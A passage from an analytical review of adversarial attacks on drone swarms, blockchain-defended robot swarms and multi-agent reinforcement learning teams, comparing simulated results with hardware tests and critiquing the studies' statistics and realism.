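| Simulated missions that failed | Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | Search and rescue, 15 drones | Navigation between three points, 6 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| SwarmFlawFinder | 76% | 85% | 29% |
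| RSFuzz, one attack drone | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| RSFuzz, several attack drones | 97% | 99.7% | 66% |

In simulation, one attack drone guided by RSFuzz has an attack effect of 88 percentage points on Adaptive Swarm. A random version, which placed the attack drone anywhere around a randomly chosen victim, made only 14% of missions fail. Most of the harm therefore comes from positioning the attack drone well. RSFuzz does this by simulating the victims' next move before choosing the attack drone's, which is much easier for a developer to do than for an outsider.

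The version with several attack drones has the highest failure rates but is the least realistic. Only one of the drones is active at a time, and the simulation lets an attack drone appear instantly in a new position. No real drone can do this, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen in flight. The version with one attack drone limits the drone to a maximum speed.

RSFuzz also shows how much a search depends on its score. With several attack drones, it found 25 distinct flaws in Adaptive Swarm, compared with 20 for SwarmFlawFinder, but it missed all three flaws that made the swarm stall or finish late. A developer who used only RSFuzz might therefore conclude that the swarm never gets stuck. Zhou and colleagues explain that, in a crowded scene, the rule about obstacles dominated the score and steered the search towards crashes, which ended the missions before they could run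 out of time.

Zhou and colleagues tested some of the flaws in flight on Crazyflie drones, again using Adaptive Swarm. In the case they illustrate, the attack drone occupied a place that the formation planner had assigned to one of the victims. The planner ignored obstacles, and a separate part of the controller steered around them. The victim swerved away from the attack drone and collided with a teammate. As with SwarmFlawFinder, the flights confirm that the failure can happen on real drones, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many flights they made or how many ended in a collision.

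### Collisions caused by another drone's position

*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) searches for cases in which a false GPS position for one drone makes a different drone crash. All its results come from simulation, in which the researchers changed the position readings in the simulator's software.

The attack exploits a conflict between the rule that drones stay in formation and the rule that they avoid obstacles. If a false position makes one drone appear to drift away, a neighbour moves after it to keep the formation, and the pull may be strong enough to overcome the push away from an obstacle. Neither rule is faulty on its own, but the false position upsets the balance the developers set for normal flight.

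SwarmFuzz tested 600 missions with a hand-written controller called the Vicsek algorithm, 100 for each combination of three swarm sizes and two sizes of position error. None of the missions had a collision without an attack. In 48.8% of missions, a search over different drones and timings found at least one attack that caused a crash. The chance that a particular false position would cause a crash is presumably much lower.

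In the 2026 extension, Yao and colleagues found successful attacks on a second controller, the Olfati-Saber algorithm, in 86.5% of missions. The original method had found none, which a developer could have mistaken for a sign of safety. It relied on a model of which drones influence each other, and that model didn't suit the second swarm. The new method tests the influence directly by simulating the mission with no false position and with the longest attack allowed, then checking whether the victim passes the obstacle on different sides. If it does, an attack of some length in between may make it hit the obstacle, and the program searches for one by repeatedly halving the range.

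The success rates below are averages over the two sizes of position error.

| Swarm size | Vicsek, original search | Vicsek, new search | Olfati-Saber, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 35% | 38.5% | 68% |
| 10 drones | 47.5% | 53.5% | 93% |
| 15 drones | 64% | 88.5% | 98.5% |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable in every column. RSFuzz showed the same trend with a different kind of attack. With one attack drone, the failure rate in the navigation task rose from 52% for six drones to 87% for ten. Yao and colleagues attribute their result to crowding. In the original Vicsek missions, the closest drone passed within 4 metres of the obstacle in 20% of the five-drone missions and 98% of the 15-drone missions. They used the same size of starting area for every swarm, so the larger swarms were also denser. A large swarm with more space between its drones might be less vulnerable.

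Part of the increase may also come from counting a mission as a success if any attack on it works, since larger swarms offer more attacks to try. Five drones form 20 pairs of one drone with a false position and one victim, while 15 drones form 210. If every pair had an independent 2% chance of allowing a collision, a search through all of them would succeed in 33% of five-drone missions and 99% of 15-drone missions, although no pair would be more vulnerable. The success rate per mission is relevant to an attacker who can choose the best pair, but the risk to each pair matters more when a random drone's GPS fails.

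A flight test of these attacks seems feasible, since the developers of the Vicsek algorithm had already flown it with 30 drones. The outcome is hard to predict from the simulations, which left out wind and other disturbances. If the false position is too brief, the victim still passes the obstacle on its original side, and if it lasts too long, the victim passes safely on the other side. A gust of wind could therefore prevent a crash that happened in simulation or cause one that didn't.

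## Robots that report false readings to their swarm

A robot can also mislead its swarm by reporting something it didn't measure. Researchers at IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, have studied this with a deliberately simple task. Small wheeled robots wander over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the share of white tiles, which is 25%. Some of the robots, called Byzantine robots, report a false share. The controllers and the false reports are both hand-written, so the experiments are a useful comparison for learned attacks on learned controllers.

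Working in simulation, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo warned in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (2018) that one or more Byzantine robots may be enough to break the coordination methods that swarms use. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo tested a defence on up to 24 physical robots and 120 simulated ones.

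### A deposit for every report

The robots are Pi-pucks, which are e-pucks with an added Raspberry Pi. Once a second, each robot checks whether the floor beneath it is black or white, and its estimate is the share of white readings so far. It drives at random regardless of what the others report, so false reports can change the swarm's estimate but not the robots' paths.

The defence makes robots pay tokens to report readings. The robots keep the accounts themselves, without a central server. Each robot stores a copy of a blockchain, a shared record in which each block of entries is cryptographically linked to the one before. A program called a smart contract runs on the blockchain, and all the robots agree on its results. The blockchain also stops a robot from spending the same tokens in two parts of the swarm. The robots exchange blocks over Wi-Fi, but only with neighbours within about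 10 centimetres.

Every robot receives 20 tokens when the blockchain reaches block 1, then again at blocks 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these payments soon become rare. Reporting an estimate requires a deposit of 40 tokens. When the contract has collected as many reports as there are robots, it averages them. In every later round, it rejects the reports that are too far from the current average and calculates a new average from the rest. Robots with accepted reports get their deposits back, plus an equal share of the rejected robots' deposits.

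If 16 robots report and the contract rejects three of the reports, the three robots that sent them lose 40 tokens each. The other 13 get their 40 tokens back plus an equal share of the 120 lost, about 9.2 tokens each. A robot that keeps reporting 0% soon has no income except the basic payments, and it needs two of those for each new false report. In ten-hour simulations, robots that sent false reports averaged five in the first hour, one in the second and one more in the remaining eight. The honest robots reported more often as their tokens accumulated.

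The system sometimes penalizes honest robots for bad luck. In one simulated run, two of them reported before they had sampled enough of the floor, lost their deposits and earned far less than the other honest robots from then on. This did little harm because the swarm had plenty of other honest robots.

### Errors with and without protection

In the main test, 24 robots shared an arena measuring 1.9 by 1.9 metres, and 0, 3, 6 or 9 of them always reported 0%. Strobel and colleagues ran each version five times on physical robots and 20 times in simulation. The five physical runs with no false reporters gave them a baseline without an attack, which the e-puck gathering tests and the Robotarium test lacked.

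When no robots reported false readings, the median error was 0.6 percentage points both on the physical robots and in simulation. When nine did, it stayed below 2.2 points in both. A simple average of nine reports of 0% and 15 of 25% would be off by 9.4 points. In another test, a quarter of the robots in swarms of 8, 16 and 24 reported false readings. The median error stayed below 2.1 points with the token economy but exceeded 6.5 points with a simple average.

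The researchers calculated the simple averages after each run instead of running an unprotected swarm. This shortcut is fair because the reports don't affect how the robots move, so an unprotected swarm would have collected much the same readings.

With nine robots reporting false readings, the attack effect on protected robots was thus at most about 1.6 points, compared with roughly 9 points for a simple average. The effect on protected robots in simulation was also at most about 1.6 points. The article gives no exact values for these cases, and a transfer ratio between two such small effects would be sensitive to noise. Readers can still calculate the ratio from the published dataset, which contains every robot's own estimates and the contract's averages, with physical and simulated runs in separate folders. Five physical runs are enough to show that the defence worked, but not to detect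 a small difference from the simulator.

The close match is good evidence that the simulator handles this task well, but the task is not very sensitive to the reality gap. The false reading is the same number in both settings, and a robot that slips or turns late still samples a random part of the floor. In the gathering task, the same slip would change what every other robot sees.

In tests run only in simulation, the defence also coped with robots that reported random values and with new arrangements of the tiles. With 120 simulated robots in a proportionally larger arena, the median error stayed below 3 points, and agreement took less than twice as long as with eight. False reports slowed agreement on the physical robots too, because the contract had to wait for more valid reports. Running the blockchain raised the average load on a robot's processor from about 5% to 31%.

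### How far from the average a report may be

The contract's protection depends on how much an accepted report may differ from the average. Strobel and colleagues give this limit as 0.20, or 20 percentage points. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), gives it as 0.10 and bases its own attack on that figure.

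Simple arithmetic helps to resolve this disagreement. The first round has no filter, so false reports lower the average that the contract uses to check later reports. The values below assume that every robot reports once in that round and that honest robots measure exactly 25%.

| Liars among 24 robots | First average | Distance of a 0% report | Distance of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.9% | 21.9 points | 3.1 points |
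| 6 | 18.8% | 18.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 9 | 15.6% | 15.6 points | 9.4 points |

The robots probably used a limit of 10 points (0.10), which rejects the lies in all three rows and accepts the typical honest report. With a limit of 20 points, the contract would accept the lies of six or nine liars and return their deposits. The error would then usually stay close to that of a simple average, but it did not.

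By the same arithmetic, the defence should fail if more than 40% of the first reports are 0%, because honest reports are then more than 10 points from the average and the contract starts rejecting them. Nine liars out of 24 robots is 37.5%, just below that threshold. Zakir and colleagues simulated the same defence with half the robots lying at the start. They then added only honest robots, but the swarm never recovered the true value.

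### A lie just inside the limit

Zakir and colleagues simulated robots that use a smarter lie than reporting 0%. They read the swarm's current average from the contract and report a value 0.09 below it, with a little noise so that their reports aren't identical. Because the limit is 0.10, the contract accepts the report, returns the deposit and adds a share of whatever other robots have lost, so these robots never run out of tokens.

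Each lie lowers the average, and the next lie starts from the lower value. If $T$ is the true share, $b$ is the proportion of liars and $m_k$ is the average after round $k$, then

$$m_{k+1} = (1-b)\,T + b\,(m_k - 0.09),$$

as long as the contract accepts every report. The example below has eight honest robots that always measure 25%, joined by either four or ten smart liars.

| Swarm average after | 8 honest robots, 4 liars | 8 honest robots, 10 liars |
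|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Round 1 | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Round 2 | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Round 3 | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Round 4 | 20.6% | 14.8% |
| Round 5 | 20.5% | 5.8% |

With four robots reporting false readings, the drift stops at 20.5%, because the other robots' reports pull the average up as much as the false ones pull it down. In general, the final error is $0.09\,b/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the fraction of robots reporting false readings. If a third of the robots do so, the error is 4.5 percentage points.

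With ten liars, the average falls to 14.8% in the fourth round, more than 10 points below the true value, so in the fifth round the contract rejects the honest robots' reports and gives their deposits to the liars. The average then drops by 9 points a round until it reaches zero. In this idealised swarm, the collapse requires about 53% of the robots to lie. Real measurements vary, so some honest reports, mostly the highest, would fall outside the limit earlier. Rejecting them would push the average down further.

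Strobel and colleagues anticipated this attack in their supplement and expected it to do limited damage while liars are a minority. The formula supports this for a swarm with fixed membership. They suggest, among other fixes, that robots first submit a coded commitment to their estimates and reveal the values only after enough robots have committed. That would stop a liar from copying reports in the current round, but the smart liar only needs the average from the previous round, which the contract has made public.

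### Voting robots out

The danger is greater in an open swarm, where robots can join and leave, because a minority of robots reporting false readings can grow into a majority. Open membership can also improve the swarm's estimates. In a larger simulated arena, 12 honest robots struggled to estimate the share of white tiles, but adding more honest robots brought the error close to zero.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a set of voting rules run by a smart contract, to expel suspects. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent reports and proposes a vote if it finds a suspect. Once half the swarm, and at least five robots, have proposed a vote, the contract collects lists of suspects for five more blocks. It then expels every robot that appears on at least half of the lists, and on at least five.

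An honest robot first looks for collusion, meaning three or more almost identical reports. If it finds none, it suspects robots whose reports are unusually far from the average, with a threshold that widens when reports vary more. Liars instead nominate as suspects the robots whose reports are closest to the average. In principle, every robot could use a different secret test, so that liars couldn't tailor their reports to a published limit, but in the experiments all the honest robots used the same test.

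Newcomers can't vote until they have submitted $\alpha$ valid estimates. Zakir and colleagues compared $\alpha = 1$ with $\alpha = 10$ in three simulated experiments, each starting with 12 robots and repeated ten times per setting. They clustered the white tiles in two corners, which made honest reports vary more and honest robots easier to mistake for ones reporting false readings.

In the first experiment, four of the 12 original robots lied. Three newcomers replaced each expelled robot, and each newcomer had a 50% chance of being a liar. Against robots that always reported 0%, both settings expelled a similar share of the liars, but $\alpha = 10$ expelled fewer honest robots. Against smart liars, $\alpha = 10$ also expelled a much larger share of the liars. Smart liars still made up about a third of the swarm, and the error stayed within 5 points for both settings, which is consistent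 with the 4.5 points the formula gives for that share.

The second experiment tested an attempted takeover. The original robots all reported their actual readings, but every robot that joined later reported false ones. Two joined at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined each time the swarm expelled a robot. Even when the swarm correctly expelled a robot for false reporting, it ended up with one more such robot than before.

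| Takeover experiment (simulation) | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of liars | up to 100% | up to 80% |
| Share of liars at the end | still high | below 33% |
| Estimation error at the end | still high | lower |

With $\alpha = 1$, the robots reporting false readings gained votes almost immediately and used them to expel the original robots. In some cases this also stopped the blockchain, because only the original robots could create new blocks and the rules require more than half of them to take turns. Expelling six of the 12 would be enough to stop it. Without new blocks, the swarm couldn't expel anyone or update its estimate.

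The recovery with $\alpha = 10$ came in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding robots that reported false readings. They stopped so they could measure detection without the effect of new arrivals, which is reasonable, but a real attacker could keep adding them. The result shows that a swarm can recover after an attack ends, which is easier than recovering during one.

In the third experiment, half of the newcomers were honest. The swarm nearly tripled in size before shrinking, and with $\alpha = 10$ it ended almost twice as large as it started, with hardly any smart liars left. It also expelled many honest robots. Zakir and colleagues attribute this partly to the collusion test, which counts similar reports as a sign of collusion, because honest robots' reports become more alike as they come to agree on the right answer.

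A waiting period only delays a patient attacker, because a new robot could report honestly ten times, gain a vote and then start lying. The researchers suggest that a DAO could detect this by checking a robot's whole history. However, the version they tested looks only at recent reports, and none of the dishonest robots in their tests waited before lying.

### One physical run for each configuration

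Zakir and colleagues ran only the takeover experiment on physical robots. They adapted it to their equipment and started with eight honest Pi-pucks in a one-square-metre arena. The robots checked for others sending false readings every two and a half minutes, and replacements arrived two minutes after an expulsion. Once 24 robots were active, no more could join, and the run continued for two more rounds of removals, up to a limit of 15 minutes.

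The researchers tested robots that always reported 0% and smart liars, each with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$. They ran each of these four configurations once on physical robots, then repeated the adapted experiment ten times per configuration in simulation and plotted the physical run over the simulated results. They describe the fall in the number of robots as "qualitatively similar" on hardware and in simulation.

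Matching the simulation to the physical arena was the right way to make this comparison. The four runs also show that real robots can carry out the whole procedure, from proposing a vote to expelling a suspect, with short-range links and imperfect sensors. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because a vote fails if too few lists arrive in time.

But one physical run can't show how often the swarm would resist a takeover. Even if that run falls among ten simulated ones, the physical and simulated averages could still differ quite a lot. The hardware comparison also doesn't establish that $\alpha = 10$ works better, because it has only one run for each setting. The shaded bands in the plots are 99% confidence intervals for the simulated average, so a normal physical run could fall outside them. It is better to compare the physical run with the lines for individual simulated runs.

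The plots compare the size of the swarm and the number of liars in it, but not the error in the swarm's estimate, so the published comparison doesn't show how far smart liars pulled the physical robots' answer from 25%, even though the lie was meant to shift that answer. The physical swarm was also more crowded. It started with eight robots per square metre, versus about 3.4 in the main simulations. Crowding brings more robots within range of each other and should help votes spread.

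Zakir and colleagues tested several of their main findings only in simulation. They never used robots to test original members that lie or a mixture of honest and lying newcomers, and they showed only in simulation that smart liars defeat the earlier filter. That last result is still quite believable, because a report 0.09 below the average passes a limit of 0.10 on any hardware. It is harder to predict which robots a real swarm would wrongly expel, because that depends on how much their sensors disagree.

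### Liars that also block the view

Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues' *Swarm Oracle* (2025) tested a different voting system in a larger set of physical trials. Twelve Pi-pucks used cameras to find red, green and blue landmarks and had to agree on the colour of the valuable one, which was red. A coded tag on each landmark, readable only from close up, showed whether it was valuable.

Each report included a colour, a vote on whether the landmark was valuable and a deposit of a fixed fraction of the robot's reputation tokens. The contract grouped similar colours and decided on a group once that group held two thirds of the possible deposits. The side with more deposited tokens won and took the losers' deposits. At the start all 12 robots had equal shares, so a decision needed eight of them. Four attackers are only half of eight, so they can't win alone, but if one honest robot votes with them by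 mistake, their side has five of the eight votes. Requiring more than eight robots would let the four attackers block every decision by staying silent.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 physical trials totaling more than 22 hours. In 160 of them, between one and four robots attacked in one of four ways, with ten trials for each combination of attack type and number of attackers. Some attackers falsely reported which landmark was valuable, some did not vote, and some combined the two by giving false reports about green and blue and not voting on red. The others stood in front of the landmark and shone blue lights to interfere with the cameras.

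The robots never reached a wrong agreement in these trials. With one or two attackers, agreement took less than 50% longer than without an attack, but with three or four the delay rose sharply. These results are much stronger evidence than a single run per configuration would provide, although the researchers paused to repair robots with lasting faults such as broken motors. In the field, robots with such faults would act as additional attackers.

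Of 400 longer simulated trials with four attackers, five ended with the attackers holding more than 60% of the tokens. The reputation system normally helped the swarm recover by taking tokens from the attackers after each correct agreement, but after a wrong agreement the same rule rewarded them. No physical trial ended this way, but that doesn't mean hardware was safer. At the simulated rate, the 40 physical trials with four attackers would have had about a 60% chance of avoiding such a failure, even if each had lasted as long as the simulated trials.

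The simulator drew its colour readings from readings the real robots' cameras had recorded. This makes the longer simulations more realistic, but it also means they don't independently test whether a simulator can predict what real cameras will record.

The attackers that blocked the view caused about as much delay as those that combined false reports with silence, but they lost reputation more slowly. Three or four of them could form a wall in front of the red landmark and keep honest robots from getting close enough to report. Like the learned attacker among the gathering e-pucks, they did harm through their position on the floor, which the contract doesn't record. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that the robots could report physical attacks and vote to expel the culprits. The swarm would then ignore the expelled robots' reports, but someone would still have to move those robots out of the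 way.

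## Attacks on learned robot teams tested only in simulation

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tried any of the attacks below on physical robots, though they might work there. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), researchers used a simulator to design patterned objects that confuse a robot acting on camera images, and the printed objects misled the real robot almost as well. Anyone can put an object in front of a camera, but the attacks on teams need abilities that an attacker has automatically only in a simulator, such as changing what every robot senses at every step or restarting the task thousands of times.

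### Making teammates see different things

Andam and colleagues designed their two low-knowledge attacks to make teammates disagree about what is around them.

For the Misalign attack, the attacker records the agents' observations and trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, $o_{-i}$. It then adds small errors $\delta$ that make the predictions as bad as possible:

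$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\lVert f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

with every component of $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Suppose two robots both measure a target 3 metres along a wall, and $f$ has learned that their measurements match. If $\epsilon$ is 10 cm, the attacker can show one robot 3.1 metres and the other 2.9, so each prediction is wrong by 20 cm. Showing both robots 3.1 metres would leave the predictions perfect, so the attack has no reason to do it, even though both robots would then miss the target. Disagreement is only a stand-in for harm.

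The Hadamard attack adds errors of a fixed size to the agents' observations without reading them. Their plus and minus signs are arranged so that any two agents' errors point at right angles to each other. For example, if two robots each receive a target's coordinates, one might see the target 10 cm too far east and 10 cm too far north, and the other 10 cm too far east and 10 cm too far south.

Andam and colleagues tested the attacks on ten tasks in which agents collect food on a grid, six in which simulated warehouse robots fetch shelves, and six StarCraft battles. In six of the ten food tasks, one or more of the attacks did at least as much damage as an attack based on an imitation of the victims' policy. Misalign was nearly as effective as a white-box attack in two StarCraft battles. The Hadamard attack was better than random noise in the food and warehouse tasks but not clearly better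 in three of the battles.

Misalign worked well with recordings of only 1,000 steps. The attack on messages in the Robotarium may have needed up to half a million, so eavesdropping is much less of an obstacle for Misalign. Andam and colleagues also measured delay, which matters for robots that run on batteries. In one food task, episodes became 6% longer with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 286% longer with $\epsilon = 0.75$.

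On physical robots, the hardest part would be altering the victims' observations at every step. Misalign stays strong when the attacker alters the observations of at least half the team. In a StarCraft battle with ten units, each receiving 105 numbers, attacking all of them means altering up to 1,050 numbers per step. The Hadamard attack needs to shift each input separately. Andam and colleagues compare it to GPS or lidar spoofing, but a false GPS position shifts all the inputs calculated from it together.

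Real inputs also constrain one another. The gathering e-pucks received the sine and cosine of each angle, and the squares of these two numbers must add up to 1. Adding 0.1 to both 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.7 and 0.9, whose squares add up to 1.3. No angle has that sine and cosine, so a one-line check would catch the attack. An attacker could avoid this by falsifying the angle itself, but would then have far fewer numbers to change. Nobody has tested how much damage such an attack would still do.

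### Attacking the units that come to help

When one member of a team has a problem, others often change their behavior to compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this by disrupting one agent, then the agents most likely to help it.

The attacker replaces the first victim's action with the one that a network trained to estimate the whole team's future reward, $Q^{\text{tot}}$, rates worst:

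$$\tilde a^i = \arg\min_{a^i} Q^{\text{tot}}(s, a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i}).$$

Here $s$ is the full state and $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ are the other agents' actions. The attacker then calculates how this loss would change each teammate's value estimates if the team learned from it. The teammates whose preferences between actions would change most are the likely helpers, and the attacker replaces their actions for the next three steps. The attacker chooses when to act using another network, which predicts the coming states and estimates when an attack would harm the team most.

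In six StarCraft battles, the Wolfpack attack did far more damage than EGA, an earlier attack that changes the actions of one unit at a time. Lee and colleagues also developed a defence, WALL, by training the team against Wolfpack. ROMANCE, an older defence, trains the team against EGA.

| Average share of battles won (simulation) | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
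| Undefended team (QMIX) | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Under Wolfpack, the undefended team won 84% of the time in one type of battle and only about 10% in another, a difference the averages don't show. The attack was weaker when Lee and colleagues picked the units nearest to the first victim or attacked at random times, so choosing the victims and the moment well clearly mattered.

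WALL did well against all three attacks, but its win rate dropped sharply under a new kind. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, describes an attack that splits a team into two groups, hides each group from the other and replaces some actions with ones that have little influence on the other group. Teams that had trained against this attack did better, and in two types of battle they still won about 88% of the time after losing a randomly chosen unit. Of these disturbances, the loss of a unit would be the easiest to test on real robots, since the experimenter only has to switch one off.

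Wolfpack would be very hard to reproduce on physical robots. The attacker needs the full state, the team's value networks and the ability to replace any robot's action at exactly the right step. An attacker with that much control could stop every robot, so Wolfpack makes more sense as a training method than as a realistic threat. The lay summary of *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* mentions sensor errors and lost signals, but such faults would cause the worst possible action, or hit the robots helping a teammate, only by chance.

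One Wolfpack attack lasts four steps. In that time, a robot that receives ten commands a second and drives at 10 cm per second travels only 4 cm, and it can then correct its course. StarCraft units choose from a short list of actions, so replacing a single action can make a unit retreat instead of attack, and the attacker can find the worst option by checking the whole list. The attacker can't check every option for a robot's wheel speeds, because they vary continuously.

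### Bribing robots that are still learning

In *PIMbot*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on robots that give each other rewards for cooperating. In the main task, Escape Room, a door opens only while a certain number of robots pull a lever, and a robot that leaves through it earns 10 points. A robot loses a point for moving, so it has little reason to pull the lever unless the others reward it for doing so.

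The hostile robot is a member of the team and can interfere through its payments or its own actions. For instance, it can offer a fake reward of 50 points, more than any robot could earn from the task, so that its teammates stop learning what actually opens the door. It can also stand still or act to lower the team's reward. An adaptive version calculates one update that would increase its lead over its teammates and another that would change the team's total reward, then combines them:

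$$g = \alpha_1 g_{\text{lead}} + \alpha_2 g_{\text{team}}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1.$$

The attacker chooses the weights that make $g$ as short as possible while keeping each weight at or above a set minimum. Without those minimums, this is a standard way to find a step that advances both goals when one exists.

Fake rewards reduced the final success rate to nearly zero. Standing still had the same effect with two robots when one had to pull the lever, and with four when three had to. With four robots and two pullers, the team still escaped. If $M$ robots must pull the lever and one must go through the door, the task needs $M+1$ working robots, so a team with one idle member can succeed only if it has a robot to spare. This would be true on any hardware. It also explains much of the attack's success in Stag Hunt, another of the tasks, where the team catches the stag only if every member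 takes part, so a hand-written robot that always refused would work just as well as the attack.

The adaptive attack was also effective against robots trained with Reciprocators, a newer method. When the task needed two of the four robots to pull, the attack held the success rate below 30%, compared with at least 80% without an attack. The team had a robot to spare even without the attacker's help, so the attacker must have done more than withhold it.

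One of the manipulations helped the team. When the hostile robot ignored the payments it received, it earned more than its teammates, but the team with two pullers learned the task in 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000. The researchers suggest that the hostile robot's steady behaviour made it easier for the others to adapt.

PIMbot relies heavily on unlimited resets, because its fake rewards work by changing what the victim robots learn. At one minute each, even the 10,500 episodes would take about a week of non-stop driving, and someone would have to return the robots to their starting positions every time. If the developers freeze the controllers before deployment, as in the e-puck tests, the robots no longer learn from rewards, so fake ones would not work.

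### Why a robot's computer is not a robot

The researchers ran Escape Room with simulated TurtleBot3 robots in Gazebo, an open-source simulator that models physics and sensors. They also ran the attack on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of the kind robots carry, and wrote that this validation "bridges the gap between simulation and practice".

The Jetson test measured computing load. The adaptive attack caused higher and more frequent peaks in processor use and slightly more heat, but it didn't overload the board. This matters because an attack that takes too long to choose each action would be useless on a moving robot.

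However, the board only ran the networks that choose actions and payments. The environment was still simulated on another machine, which sent observations to the board as numbers and applied its decisions according to the simulator's rules. Physical effects such as wheels slipping or robots blocking each other's view could not occur. The setup also hid some of the delay that a real team would face, by repeating each action while data travelled between the machines. The test involved no physical movement, so it provides no evidence about whether real victims would react as the simulated ones did. The ethics statement mentions a fenced laboratory with small robots, but the paper reports no results from them.

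### Whether resistance to one disturbance predicts resistance to another

WALL's failure against a new attack fits a large simulation study by Li and colleagues, in which resistance to one kind of disturbance often didn't carry over to another. They trained teams on 18 tasks, with 34 combinations of algorithm and training settings and five random seeds for each. They evaluated every team under 27 conditions: one undisturbed, 13 during a disturbance and 13 starting from the state a disturbance had left behind. Of the 13 disturbances, six altered observations, six altered actions and one altered the environment. Those affecting observations or actions ranged from random noise to learned attacks, and affected either the whole team mildly or one agent more strongly.

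Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to cope with mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. MADDPG coped better with altered actions, and MAPPO with altered observations.

Li and colleagues call the different kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", which is too strong. Their test shows only that correlations between kinds are lower than correlations within a kind. The test may also overstate the certainty of this result. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the published statistics imply 156 values, so the analysis probably counted each pair twice. If each pair were counted once, the $F$ statistic, which measures how clearly the groups differ, would fall from 9.5 to about 4.7 but remain significant. The study also claims that resistance to a disturbance of the whole team doesn't predict resistance to a disturbance of one agent. That claim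 is less secure, because a similar correction would lower its $F$ from 4.4 to about 2, which is not significant.

The study calls its four environments "real-world", but all four are simulators. They cover a pair of robot hands, a group of drones, road traffic and the voltage in a power grid, and the last two use real data. Li and colleagues say that policies for the hands and drones can move directly to physical robots "with the same dynamic", but real robots rarely match a simulator's dynamics exactly. Varying a vehicle's top speed is a fair test of the reality gap, but some of the other changes to the environments aren't physical. For example, a different penalty for drone collisions changes the score without changing how the drones fly.

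### Failures that need no attacker

A physical test of any of these attacks would also need runs without an attack for comparison, which the e-puck and Robotarium tests lacked. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026), researchers ran one learned driving policy, without retraining, in a simulator, in a more realistic digital copy of their laboratory and on small physical vehicles. Even without an attack, collisions increased from the simulator to the digital copy and again on the physical vehicles.

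An attack could also look more damaging than it is if the robots start from positions where the team would have failed anyway. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such starting positions. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how much they can still earn, so if one expects 100 points and another expects 20, they may be about to work against each other. In most of the paper's simulated tests, choosing starting positions with a large disagreement exposed more failures than standard search methods did.

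## Why an attack's effect changes between simulation and hardware

A learned policy often performs worse on real robots than in a simulator, but that alone doesn't settle whether an attack on it will do more harm there or less. The attack effect is the difference between two scores, and moving to hardware can change both. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the change in a single policy's score its performance gap. They use the absolute value, but for attacks the sign matters, so let $g = P_{\text{hardware}} - P_{\text{simulation}}$. Subtracting one attack effect from the other then gives

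$$E_{\text{hardware}} - E_{\text{simulation}} = g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Suppose moving from simulation to hardware lowers the undisturbed team's score by 20 points. If it also lowers the attacked team's score by 20, the attack's effect stays the same. If the attacked team loses 30, the effect grows by 10 points, and if it loses only 5, the effect shrinks by 15. Whether noise, delay or friction increases or reduces the attack's effect therefore depends on which team it hurts more.

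### Sensing noise

Many simulators model sensor noise as random errors of a fixed size. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors depend on distance, lighting, surfaces and motion, and often persist from one reading to the next. Persistent errors are harder to remove because averaging ten readings cuts the typical error to about a third only if the errors are independent, and doesn't reduce an error that all ten share.

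Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, measured some of these problems on small wheeled robots with no attacker present. The original infrared sensor missed a robot 25 cm away half the time and could not detect one farther away. A laser sensor with a range of 2 metres was much better, but at their top speed of 20 cm per second the robots still reacted too late to one another. Sensing became nearly perfect at 9 cm per second, so the researchers made that the speed limit.

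If robots' sensors miss half of their neighbours, an attack that depends on them seeing the hostile robot would be weaker. In the You Shall Not Pass game, the runner almost always won once it could no longer observe its opponent. However, the same sensors would miss loyal robots too, and a group that is already losing track of its members should be easier to break up.

Noise on physical robots can also disable a safeguard. In *Experimental Setup and Software Pipeline to Evaluate Optimization based Autonomous Multi-Robot Search Algorithms* (2025), a search algorithm included a penalty meant to keep teammates from heading for the same place. The penalty applied only under a condition that the noisy physical robots did not meet, so they kept converging on similar locations. The researchers replaced it with a penalty that changed gradually with distance. With the original penalty, an attacker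 would have found it easier to draw the team to one spot on hardware than in simulation.

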